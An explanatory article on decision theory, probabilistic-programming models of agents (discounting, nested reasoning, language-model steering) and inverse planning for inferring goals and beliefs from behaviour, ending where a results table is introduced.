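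The larger model instead kept choosing the best arm it had found so far, and after 50 pulls it had tried only about 65% of the arms. A model can fail to explore in this way even if it draws no false conclusions from its own choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models two equally good arms. At its least random setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the first arm 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across runs, compared with 18 for people, so many runs stayed mostly with one arm. This may not reflect false conclusions either, because the models tended to start with the first arm and early rewards encouraged them to stay with it.

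### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two calculations in the prize-or-frog game correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under both theories, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. Causal decision theory weights each outcome's utility by P(o | do(a)), as earlier sections did, while evidential decision theory weights it by P(o | a).

The theories differ only when something other than the action's effects links the action to the outcome. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth 0, and the model can take a sure 0.8 instead of opening a box. The evidential calculation, using the expert's records, gives each box a value of 1, so the model opens one. The causal calculation gives each box a value of 0.5, so the model takes the 0.8.

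The mouse on ice can make the same mistake. Suppose it has learned from mice that could see the cheese and always went towards it. Those mice succeeded 75% of the time whichever way they went, failing only when they slipped. If our mouse, which can't see the cheese, uses these figures, it is indifferent between left and right. The causal calculation still gives a probability of success of 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left.

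Philosophers usually discuss a fictional case in which smoking is harmless, but a genetic trait causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Suppose 20% of people have the trait. Of these, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer, compared with 20% and 5% of people without it. The probability of cancer is then 0.28 for smokers and 0.08 for non-smokers, so a follower of evidential decision theory seems to have a reason not to smoke. The causal calculation gives a probability of 0.14 whether the person smokes or not.

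### Putting the agent's reasons in the network

Few supporters of evidential decision theory would accept the mouse's reasoning, since the mouse knows that it hasn't seen the cheese. The AI researchers Abram Demski and Paul Christiano have argued that the two theories agree when the agent's reasons for acting are themselves in the network. Let R stand for these reasons, and suppose that the agent knows R and that hidden facts Θ can influence its action only through R. Then R blocks the path between Θ and the action, so

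P(Θ | a, r) = P(Θ | r) = P(Θ | do(a), r)

The action has the same effects in both calculations, so the expected utilities are the same. In the prize-or-frog game, the expert opens box 1 because the prize is there, while the model opens it because of a random draw. A network that records which of these produced the choice gives a probability of ½ under either theory. Similarly, if the genetic trait affects smoking only through a craving, a person who notices the craving already has that evidence about the trait, and deciding to smoke adds no more.

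The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in a similar way in the 1980s. David Lewis objected that people don't always know their own motives. Someone who doesn't notice the craving may still learn about the trait from finding themselves about to smoke, and then the two theories disagree again.

A different problem arises if R makes it certain that the mouse will go right. The probability of going left is then zero, so calculating P(cheese | left, R) requires dividing by zero. The causal calculation avoids this because do(left) sets the direction regardless of what the mouse was going to do. In Demski's version of the argument, R includes the probability that the agent will choose each action, and the conditional probabilities stay defined because every action has at least a small chance of being chosen.

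The randomness must then be independent of anything else that affects the outcome. Suppose the mouse goes left only when its leg twitches, and its leg twitches only on very cold days, when the mouse slips half the time. It would record a 50% success rate for going left, although going left succeeds only 30% of the time on an ordinary day. If the twitches were independent of the weather, they would work like a randomised experiment and give the correct figure.

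Other critics object to assigning a probability to one's own choice. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent can't sensibly predict what it will do while it is still deciding. Influence diagrams fit this view, since a decision node has no probability table until someone solves the diagram. Ortega and colleagues observe that control theory and reinforcement learning also keep the agent outside the probabilistic model and use each action only to select a distribution over outcomes, which automatically avoids self-delusion. A language model trained to predict text lacks this protection because it draws its actions from the same distribution it uses for prediction.

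Even when the two theories agree, the answer depends on how the modeller draws the graph. In Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice, it matters whether the prediction depends on the agent's earlier state or on the same reasoning that produces the choice. In the second case, a complete graph would have to include the agent's calculation of what to do.

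## Agents written as probabilistic programs

An influence diagram describes a decision, and a separate procedure solves it. A probabilistic program can include that procedure as a model of how the agent deliberates, which a modeller can then edit. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2017) builds up such agents from a few lines of code.

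Their simplest agent, Tom, chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. The Italian restaurant serves a bad meal 20% of the time, a good one 60% and a spectacular one 20%. The French restaurant serves a bad meal 5% of the time, a good one 90% and a spectacular one 5%. Tom's utilities are −10 for a bad meal, 6 for a good one and 8 for a spectacular one. The program needs one new instruction, *factor*(x), which multiplies the weight of a run by exp(x), whereas *condition* either keeps the run or rejects it.

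```
tom():
    place = sample(italian: 0.5, french: 0.5)
    factor(beta * mean(infer(enjoyment(place))))
    return place
```

Here *enjoyment* draws a meal and returns its utility, and *mean* takes the average of a distribution. The expected utility is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one. With β = 1, *infer*(tom) is the softmax policy, and Tom picks the French restaurant with probability 0.89.

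The position of the inner *infer* affects Tom's choice. If the second line were factor(beta * enjoyment(place)), each run would draw a single meal and be weighted by that meal alone. Tom would then pick the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62, because spectacular meals have such large weights. Exact conditioning produced the same optimism in the gambling example, but here it comes from leaving out the average over meals.

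### Acting and evaluating

When an agent acts repeatedly, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next, and what it does next depends on the values of its later actions. The textbook writes this as two functions that call each other:

```
act(state, time_left):
    action = sample(uniform(actions))
    factor(beta * value(state, action, time_left))
    return action

value(state, action, time_left):
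    now = utility(state, action)
    if time_left == 1: return now
    future():
        next_state  = transition(state, action)
        next_action = sample(infer(act(next_state, time_left - 1)))
        return value(next_state, next_action, time_left - 1)
    return now + mean(infer(future))
```

The calls end when time runs out. Since *value* samples the next action from *act*, the agent predicts its own future mistakes correctly. For example, the mouse on the dry floor chooses between a room with one full bowl (worth 1) and one empty bowl, and a room with two bowls worth 0.8 each. At β = 1, the mouse expects to pick the empty bowl 27% of the time if it enters the first room, so that room is worth 0.73 to it and it slightly prefers the other. It prefers the room with the full bowl only if β is above about 1.4. At β = 10, it goes there with probability 0.88, compared with 0.79 under maximum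 entropy control, which adds value to the other room for offering two good options.

The agent also accounts for possible accidents. In one of the textbook's examples, a hiking agent can reach a peak by a short path above a steep drop or by a longer, safer one. It takes the short path when its steps always go where it intends, and the long one when a tenth of them slip sideways.

As written, this program repeats many of the same computations. If an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay put, there are 19,683 possible sequences of nine moves, but these sequences lead to only 19 positions. The usual remedy is caching, which stores the result of each function call and reuses it when the call is repeated. With caching, the running time grows polynomially in the number of states and time steps instead of exponentially in the number of steps.

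### Acting on beliefs

An agent that can't see the state needs a belief about it, and a short program with its own *condition* statement can update that belief:

```
update(belief, action, observation):
    state = transition(sample(belief), action)
    condition(observe(state) == observation)
    return state
```

The functions *act* and *value* now take a belief in place of a state. To evaluate an action, the agent simulates the observations that might follow, runs *infer*(update) on each, and works out what it would do with the resulting belief. The agent therefore values information by how much it would improve its later choices, with no separate reward for curiosity. *Belief Programming in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2024) presents a small language, P-BLIMP, that updates the belief state automatically as a program runs.

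Planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation, and people probably take shortcuts. The textbook's "update-myopic" agent takes one by assuming that it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. The code is the same except that *value* stops using observations to update the belief after the cutoff. Suppose each sniff lowers the mouse's utility by 0.005. The optimal mouse sniffs once and sniffs again only if the first smell points left, which raises its expected utility by 0.014 before subtracting an average of 0.006 for the sniffs. A mouse that expects to learn only from its next sniff never sniffs at all, because one sniff can't change its direction.

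The shortcut works well in bandit problems, where an agent can test any arm at any time, but badly when useful information is several steps away. The textbook's example is a visitor to a foreign city who knows that one of two distant restaurants is excellent and the other bad, but not which is which. A myopic visitor assumes that the two will still be impossible to tell apart on arrival, and so sees no point in walking there.

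### Biases as edits

Softmax noise makes an agent's errors random, but many human errors are predictable. The textbook describes a smoker who knows the risks, wants to quit, and smokes every day. Treating the smoking as noise would imply that the smoker is erratic in general, and false beliefs can't easily explain it because the smoker is well informed.

One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the effect. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). After 30 days, the $100 is available immediately and worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and worth 55, so the agent switches to preferring the $100. Exponential discounting doesn't cause such reversals, because the ratio of the two rewards' discounted values stays the same as they come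 closer.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add this to the program by passing a delay to both functions and discounting *utility* accordingly. They then have to decide what the agent believes about its future self, which takes one line (leaving out the time limit):

```
next_action = sample(infer(act(next_state, delay + 1)))   # naive
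next_action = sample(infer(act(next_state, 0)))           # sophisticated
```

When the agent actually reaches the next state, it will choose with a delay of zero, because its options there will be immediate. The sophisticated agent predicts this, while the naive agent assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does today.

Suppose a mouse is two steps from a crumb worth 4, and cheese worth 10 lies two steps beyond it. A detour that avoids the crumb reaches the cheese in six steps. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

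| | At the start | Next to the crumb |
|---|---|---|
| Crumb | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Cheese by the short path | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Cheese by the detour | 1.43 | not available |

The naive mouse sets off along the short path to get the cheese but eats the crumb when it reaches it. The sophisticated mouse foresees that it would do the same on that path, so it compares the crumb's value of 1.33 with the detour's 1.43 and takes the detour. If the detour took eight steps, the cheese would be worth only 1.11, and the sophisticated mouse would knowingly go for the crumb. Both mice have the same preferences and discount rate.

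Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people looking for dinner. The naive person heads for a vegetarian café but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same chain was closer to the starting point. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. A fully rational agent with consistent preferences would take neither route, and these inefficiencies help observers infer what someone wants, which is the subject of the next section.

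### Programs that condition on other programs

So far, an inner *infer* has represented an agent's reasoning about its surroundings or its future self. It can also represent reasoning about another agent. Stuhlmüller's thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (2015), describes the advantage over earlier formalisms as the ability to represent conditioning within a model, in addition to a statistician conditioning the model itself.

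His 2014 paper with Noah Goodman, *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, develops the idea and is the source of the textbook's meeting game. The game has the same two bars and 55% habit as Tolpin and Dobkin's example, but now Bob wants to meet Alice too, and they have to choose without contacting each other.

```
alice(depth):
    mine = sample(popular: 0.55, other: 0.45)
    his  = sample(infer(bob(depth - 1)))
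    condition(mine == his)
    return mine

bob(depth):
    mine = sample(popular: 0.55, other: 0.45)
    if depth > 0:
        hers = sample(infer(alice(depth)))
        condition(mine == hers)
    return mine
```

At depth 0, Bob follows his habit and goes to the popular bar with probability 0.55. An Alice who models this Bob goes there with probability 0.60, as before. A Bob who models that Alice goes there with probability 0.65, and the next Alice with probability 0.69. Each level multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so *alice*(10), which contains 19 nested models, chooses the popular bar with probability 0.98. With enough levels, a slight shared habit makes both almost certain to go there, although neither has any other reason to favour that bar.

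The result depends on both Alice and Bob wanting to meet. In one of the textbook's exercises, Bob wants to avoid Alice and she knows it. Changing == to != in Bob's program makes the predictions oscillate as the recursion depth increases. Alice's probability alternates between 0.60 and 0.50, and Bob's between 0.55 and 0.45. The two programs' answers would be consistent with each other at 0.55 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob, but the recursion never reaches these values, so the prediction depends on the depth at which the modeller stops.

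The meeting game would give the same answers without nesting. For example, *alice*(2) is the probability that four people with the same habit are all in the popular bar, given that they are all in the same bar. In other cases the nesting is essential, as in the textbook's example about language. Someone plants three seeds, and a speaker reports that "some" have sprouted. Taken literally, this fits one, two or three sprouts equally well. The speaker prefers sentences that would lead a literal listener to the truth, and weights each one by the square of the probability that the listener, on hearing it, would assign to the true number.

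If all three had sprouted, the speaker would say "all" with probability 0.90 and "some" with probability 0.10. A listener who models this speaker and hears "some" therefore lowers the probability that all three sprouted from 0.33 to 0.05.

If the modeller merges the two programs into one, this inference disappears. The weight of "some" is 1/9 whether one, two or three seeds sprouted, so the probability of three stays at 0.33. The nested version differs because *infer* first divides by the total weight of the sentences available to the speaker, and this total is larger when "all" is also true. Conditioning always involves this rescaling, called normalisation. Jacobs and colleagues draw it as a shaded box around part of a diagram. They give rules for what can move out of a box, and their 2025 paper adds rules for when a box can be deleted. In the meeting game, Bob's box can be deleted because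 his total weight doesn't depend on Alice's bar, but the speaker's box has to stay because the speaker's total depends on how many seeds sprouted.

### What nesting costs

Each level of reasoning multiplies the work of the level below. Running every *infer* in *alice*(10) by guess and check takes, on average, about 153,000 draws from the innermost Bob for a single accepted answer. Caching reduces this to 20 small tables, one for each level. Stuhlmüller's thesis gives a general caching algorithm that merges and reuses repeated parts of the computation. It needs discrete choices and helps most when subproblems recur.

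Programs too large for exact computation have to rely on samples, and nested sampling is biased. Suppose each run of Tom's program estimates a restaurant's expected utility by averaging the utilities of simulated meals. The correct probability for the French restaurant is 0.89, but however many times the program runs, it gives 0.38 with one meal per estimate, 0.72 with ten and 0.875 with a hundred. The errors don't cancel, because exponentiating an overestimate adds more weight than exponentiating an equal underestimate removes.

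Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018) show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that the mean squared error of a smooth nested estimate shrinks roughly as 1/N + 1/M², where N is the number of outer samples and M is the number of inner samples for each. Both N and M must therefore grow, and the best split makes N proportional to M². Reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level of nesting, and 10,000 times as many with two.

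### A pursuit through Bremen

*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) tests whether deeper reasoning helps in a more realistic setting. A chaser searches for a runner on a map of Bremen. The chaser has a 45-degree field of view, and buildings block its sight. The runner travels between two places that the chaser doesn't know. The chaser's program simulates runners who try to stay out of sight, and each simulated runner in turn simulates a simple chaser heading for a random destination. This simple chaser is the base case because it doesn't reason about anyone. The real chaser plans again after each step.

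Over 50 episodes for each pairing, the chaser detected the runner at these rates:

| | Careless runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a careless runner | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Chaser expects an evasive runner | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Careless runners mostly cross the city centre, so a chaser who expects one waits there, and an evasive runner goes round the edge. Modelling this evasion recovers some of the lost detections. The improvement from 0.36 to 0.56 is about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. The chaser with the deeper model did no worse against careless runners, although the model wrongly treated them as evasive.

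The program avoids the bias of nested Monte Carlo by exponentiating the reward for each simulated runner before averaging, which is valid for any number of inner samples. But, as in the second version of Tom's program, this makes the chaser favour paths that would do extremely well against a few of the runners it simulates. Seaman and colleagues also varied how they divided 2,048 simulated runners per step among the chaser's possible paths, using just over 4 million calls to a route planner. Simulating more runners per path generally made the estimates steadier, but the estimates became less robust when too few paths were left to compare.

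### A language that rules out clairvoyance

A general probabilistic language does not represent which agent chooses a variable. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, show how easily this causes mistakes. Say Ali goes to the more popular of two bars with probability 0.55, and Zoe gains 10 if she meets him. A natural first attempt at a program samples a bar for each of them and applies *factor*(10) if the bars match. It predicts that they will meet more than 99.99% of the time, because the *factor* statement changes Ali's choice as well as Zoe's. In a correct program, Zoe compares expected utilities of 5.5 for the popular bar and 4.5 for the other, goes to the popular bar with probability 0.73, and meets Ali 52% of the time.

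The language memo makes the programmer state who chooses, thinks and observes what. If Zoe's choice depends directly on Ali's bar, which she doesn't know, memo reports an error and does not run the program. Her choice can depend only on her expectation of where he will be. The same rule would exclude the meeting game as the textbook writes it, since Alice conditions on a bar that she can't see. If Alice and Bob instead weigh expected utilities, with a utility of 10 for meeting, their probabilities of choosing the popular bar rise from 0.55 to 0.73 and then 0.99, compared with 0.60 and then 0.65 in the textbook version.

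Chandra and colleagues propose that the memo language is itself a model of how adults understand other minds. A program describes one situation, while the language determines which situations a person can think about at all. A smaller language that can't express false beliefs could then represent a hypothesis about three-year-olds. Memo programs translate almost line by line into general probabilistic languages, so memo adds no expressive power. Its psychological content lies in the programs it doesn't allow, so the proposal is open to counterexamples. If adults sometimes reason as though another person could see something that person can't, a model of adult thinking has to allow for it.

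### Programs built from language-model calls

Every random choice so far has come from a table or a formula. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces these with calls to a language model, so the random variables are pieces of text:

```
solve(question):
    reasoning = sample(model(question))
    answer    = sample(model(question, reasoning))
    return answer
```

The paper describes several ways of using language models as programs of this form, including step-by-step reasoning, checking by a second model, and tool use. The probability of an answer is summed over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. For example, three lines of reasoning might have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and lead to the answers 12, 15 and 15. The most probable line of reasoning gives 12, but the most probable answer is 15, with a total probability of 0.6. Running the program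 many times and taking the most common answer approximates choosing the answer with the highest total probability.

Conditioning is harder, and a common shortcut, blocking forbidden words as the model writes, can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model writes two-word directions. It starts with "go" 90% of the time and "head" 10% of the time. It follows "go" with "left" 10% of the time, and "head" with "left" 90% of the time. "Go left" and "head left" therefore each have a probability of 0.09, so given that the directions end in "left", both first words are equally likely. Blocking every second word except "left" instead produces "go left" 90% of the time.

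In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) correct this by having the program write many texts in parallel. Whenever the program blocks some words, it multiplies the text's weight by the total probability of the words that remain, which is 0.1 after "go" and 0.9 after "head". It then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones, which restores the even split if there are enough texts. With only five texts, there is a 59% chance that all of them start with "go", in which case the program can't recover any that start with "head".

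Two papers from 2025 build on this method. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, applies it to tasks such as writing database queries and designing molecules. Small open models using the method outperformed models more than eight times their size. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, by Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, one model writes the steering program and smaller models carry it out.

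These programs still look like the agents above, but their steps are harder to inspect. A modeller can list every entry in the mouse's belief, whereas a language model that writes "the cheese is probably on the right" gives no number for "probably". Developers with access to the model can read the probability of that exact sentence, but the probability of its meaning is a sum over countless other phrasings. Developers who receive only text can't read either probability and have to estimate them by calling the model repeatedly. Distinguishing 0.60 from 0.65 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 400 calls, and if each call depends on another estimate of the same quality, the total is 160,000.

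The variable names are also less trustworthy. In the mouse's program, *act* receives only the belief, so the belief must account for the action. A language model that reads its own stated belief usually also reads the rest of the conversation, and may act on that instead. An experimenter can intervene by replacing the sentence stating the belief and checking whether the action changes, but this measures only how much that sentence affects the action.

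Edits become less precise for the same reason. Replacing *delay* + 1 with 0 changes what the mouse predicts about its future self without changing its preferences. Adding "you may be tempted later" to a prompt could change the model's prediction, its preferences or just its wording, and a reader can't tell which from the program.

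## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Inverse planning runs a model of an agent backwards, to work out what the agent wants and believes from what it does. A planning program gives the probability of each action for an agent with a particular goal and particular beliefs. An observer can run the program for every goal and belief under consideration and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

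AI researchers use the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for the closely related problem of estimating a reward function from behaviour.

Suppose a biologist doesn't know whether the mouse on ice loves cheese or avoids it, and considers both equally likely. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 to a lover and −1 to an avoider, and either kind of mouse would know that the cheese is probably on the right. With a softmax policy and β of about 2.1, a lover sets off to the right with probability 0.7 and an avoider with probability 0.3. After three moves to the right, the probability that the mouse loves cheese is

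0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

If the biologist sees only where the mouse ends up, slips weaken the evidence. A lover lands on the right 60% of the time and an avoider 40%, so three landings on the right raise the probability that the mouse is a lover to only 0.77.

### People as inverse planners

Psychologists call the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others theory of mind, and inverse planning began as a model of how people do it. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) reports that such a model accounts for several inferences that infants make before they can talk, and that it also fits adults' predictions numerically. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) tests several versions of the model in two experiments, covering judgements made during and after an action. *Action understanding as inverse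 planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents the approach as a general account of how people understand actions. It assumes that observers expect an agent to plan more or less rationally, given the agent's beliefs.

Inverse planning can also predict when people will choose to watch someone else. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 people played a treasure hunt in which they could either search for themselves or, for a smaller penalty, watch a better-informed player take a step. The model predicts that people will watch only if the other player's likely goal makes their next moves worth seeing. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.83 with how long they actually watched, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the participants.

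### When goals and beliefs are both unknown

The biologist's task becomes harder if the mouse's belief about the cheese is also unknown. The probabilities of going right are then:

| | Thinks the cheese is on the right | Thinks the cheese is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Loves cheese | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Avoids cheese | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that avoids cheese and thinks it is on the left behaves just like a mouse that loves cheese and thinks it is on the right. If all four combinations of preference and belief start out equally likely, seeing the mouse move right three times raises the probability of each of these two to 0.46. The probability that the mouse loves cheese stays at 0.50, however many times it goes right.

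Outside evidence about the mouse's belief helps the biologist infer its desire. If the biologist is 90% sure that the mouse thinks the cheese is on the right, three moves to the right raise the probability that it loves cheese from 0.50 to 0.84. Further moves can't raise it above 0.90, because the remaining doubt is about the belief.

Agents also reveal their beliefs and goals when they go out of their way to look at something. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives an example with three restaurants. A diner starts where only the Chinese restaurant, which is open, is visible. The diner walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one, although the Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the diner probably likes Japanese food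 best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the same walk suggests weak or inconsistent preferences. An observer who saw only the final choice would conclude in both cases that the diner prefers Chinese food.

### Temptation and bias

An observer who assumes rational planning can misread someone who gives in to temptation. The naive mouse described earlier sets off for cheese worth 10 but eats a crumb worth 4 on the way. An observer who ignores hyperbolic discounting would conclude that the mouse values the crumb more than the cheese.

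The sophisticated mouse avoids the crumb by taking a longer path. It does this only if the cheese is valuable enough to justify the extra steps but not valuable enough to make the mouse walk past the crumb. With k = 1, the detour shows that the cheese is worth between 9.3 and 12, whereas the naive mouse's behaviour shows only that the cheese is worth less than 12.

Evans and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning. They put a prior over an agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and noise level, and over whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of hyperbolic discounting. They then condition on the agent's path. When the naive diner heads for the vegetarian café but stops for doughnuts, they infer that the diner either is very erratic or values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. The sophisticated diner may instead have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was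 closed.

When Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these two paths, they cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations the same way, because temptation produces these paths only for a narrow range of utilities. Likewise, if the value of the cheese is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, a sophisticated mouse would take the detour for only 13% of the possible values.

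In another experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour past temptation on the café visit. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The café was chosen by 54% of participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 61%. This shows that people don't simply count choices, but because the interval includes 50%, it doesn't show that most of them see a preference for the café.

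### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Evans and colleagues consider only a few kinds of bias. If an observer allows any kind, behaviour places no limit on what an agent might want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. A mouse that always heads for cheese might

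- want cheese and choose the best action,
- want to avoid cheese and choose the worst action, or
- want nothing and have a reflex to approach cheese.

These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so showing the mouse where the cheese is wouldn't distinguish between them, though it would resolve the confusion between goals and beliefs. Simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation either. A program for the perverse mouse needs only two extra minus signs, one on the utility and one on the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, in general, some absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest possible one. A correct account of a person's values and biases is probably much longer.

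The observer therefore has to make assumptions that behaviour can't confirm, for example that people usually try to get what they want. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which is why Evans and colleagues use human judgements as their standard. This standard works for simple stories about lunch but less well where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority.

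### Planners that stop too early

People also fail because planning is hard. Someone who takes a wrong turn in a maze may have stopped planning too soon. Softmax noise describes this kind of mistake poorly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until a random budget runs out. The agent then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again.

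In their main example, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem, not realising it needed to collect two other keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. Some earlier methods can't interpret this behaviour because they assume the agent's goal is always achievable. A model in which the agent's search is limited gives the blue gem the highest probability, since a short-sighted agent that wanted it might well make this mistake.

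The algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent's actions go beyond it, and it drops guesses that stop matching what the agent does. In the maze, it took about three seconds to start. Standard Bayesian IRL took 55 minutes to compute policies for all the goals in advance and still did no better than chance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a version of IRL that was given the test paths in advance. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for this version of IRL. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, people switched to judging the blue gem the more likely goal, but IRL still gave the yellow one a higher probability because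 its softmax noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its last few steps. In the larger tests, however, this version of IRL identified the true goal more often than the new algorithm in all four domains three quarters of the way through the paths. The new algorithm's main advantages are therefore its speed and its similarity to human judgement.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

No model of human planning is exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors about goals. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that some errors are harmless. If the biologist assumes the wrong β for the mouse, the biologist overestimates or underestimates the value of cheese to the mouse but still knows that the mouse wants it. Mistakes about discounting or how the environment works can be much more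 serious. For instance, a biologist who thinks the mouse slips 75% of the time, when it really slips 25% of the time, would expect a lover to go left and would mistake it for an avoider. Skalse and Abate conclude that even mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They agree that someone could construct tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But they prove that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so a better model of human behaviour reliably gives a better estimate of what people want.

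The robustness tests by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fit both views. Their algorithm found the right goal for 79% of human paths in the maze and 73% in a word-building game with five possible goals, although the people weren't using its planning method. In the word game, its accuracy was 87% when simulated agents used the planning heuristic it assumed, but only 43% when they used a cruder one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the cruder heuristic making the agents behave more randomly.

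The reward models used to train language models depend on a similar assumption. Developers usually assume that when people compare two texts, the probability that they choose each one is given by a softmax of the two rewards. Any bias in those choices, such as a tendency to favour confident answers, then looks like something people value.

### Goals from actions and words

Instructions provide evidence about a person's goals that their actions alone don't. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a robot helps a person who says only part of what they mean. For example, the person might put three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives" without saying how many.

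CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the robot, and mentions a few important steps of it. For each possible goal, it computes such a plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under that plan. It multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions to get a posterior over goals. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If there are several red keys and the person asks for "the red key", the robot can bring the one that fits the person's likely goal.

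CLIPS treats the robot's own actions as interventions, for the reason Ortega and colleagues gave. A robot that conditioned on its own actions might infer from having stood still that the person's goal didn't require help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V given the same information, and than systems that used only actions or took instructions literally.

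### Agent models written by language models

All the methods so far depend on a researcher to list the possible goals and beliefs. Language models can now do much of this work. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about the diner's preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, then applied Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, this method gave the correct ranking of the three cuisines a probability of 48.4%. When asked for the probabilities directly, GPT-4o gave the correct ranking only 1.2%, less than the 5% each hypothesis would get if all 20 were equally likely. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%.

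*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model choose which variables to include. In one of its stories, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The system's initial network contains the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks they are fresh. The system then adds her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet, so arranging the roses is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

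AutoToM decides whether to add a variable by computing

score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

If the score stays low, AutoToM also looks further back in the story. The score rewards confidence rather than accuracy, so an extra variable can improve it while making the answer worse. Even so, AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it runs on. With networks specified by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating this step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

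AutoToM scored 75.5% on one of these sets, whose questions are about people looking for objects in a simulated home. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, reached 81.3% by using Llama 3.1 405B, guided by a smaller model trained on the task, to estimate the probability of each action. People scored 93.0%.

Language models can also write the code for a whole agent and its surroundings. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LIRAS that does this. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a task's instructions and pictures and writes a description of the rules, the agent's possible goals and beliefs, and the agent's movements. A conventional inverse planning program then computes the probabilities of those goals and beliefs.

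Ying and colleagues compared the results with human judgements. In one task, people judge what a student believes and wants by watching the student look for a food truck. In another, they watch an astronaut cross different kinds of terrain, and they judge how hard each is to walk on and how valuable the packages along the way are. The remaining tasks use the maze of keys and gems, sometimes with new rules. The table gives each system's correlation with human judgements.

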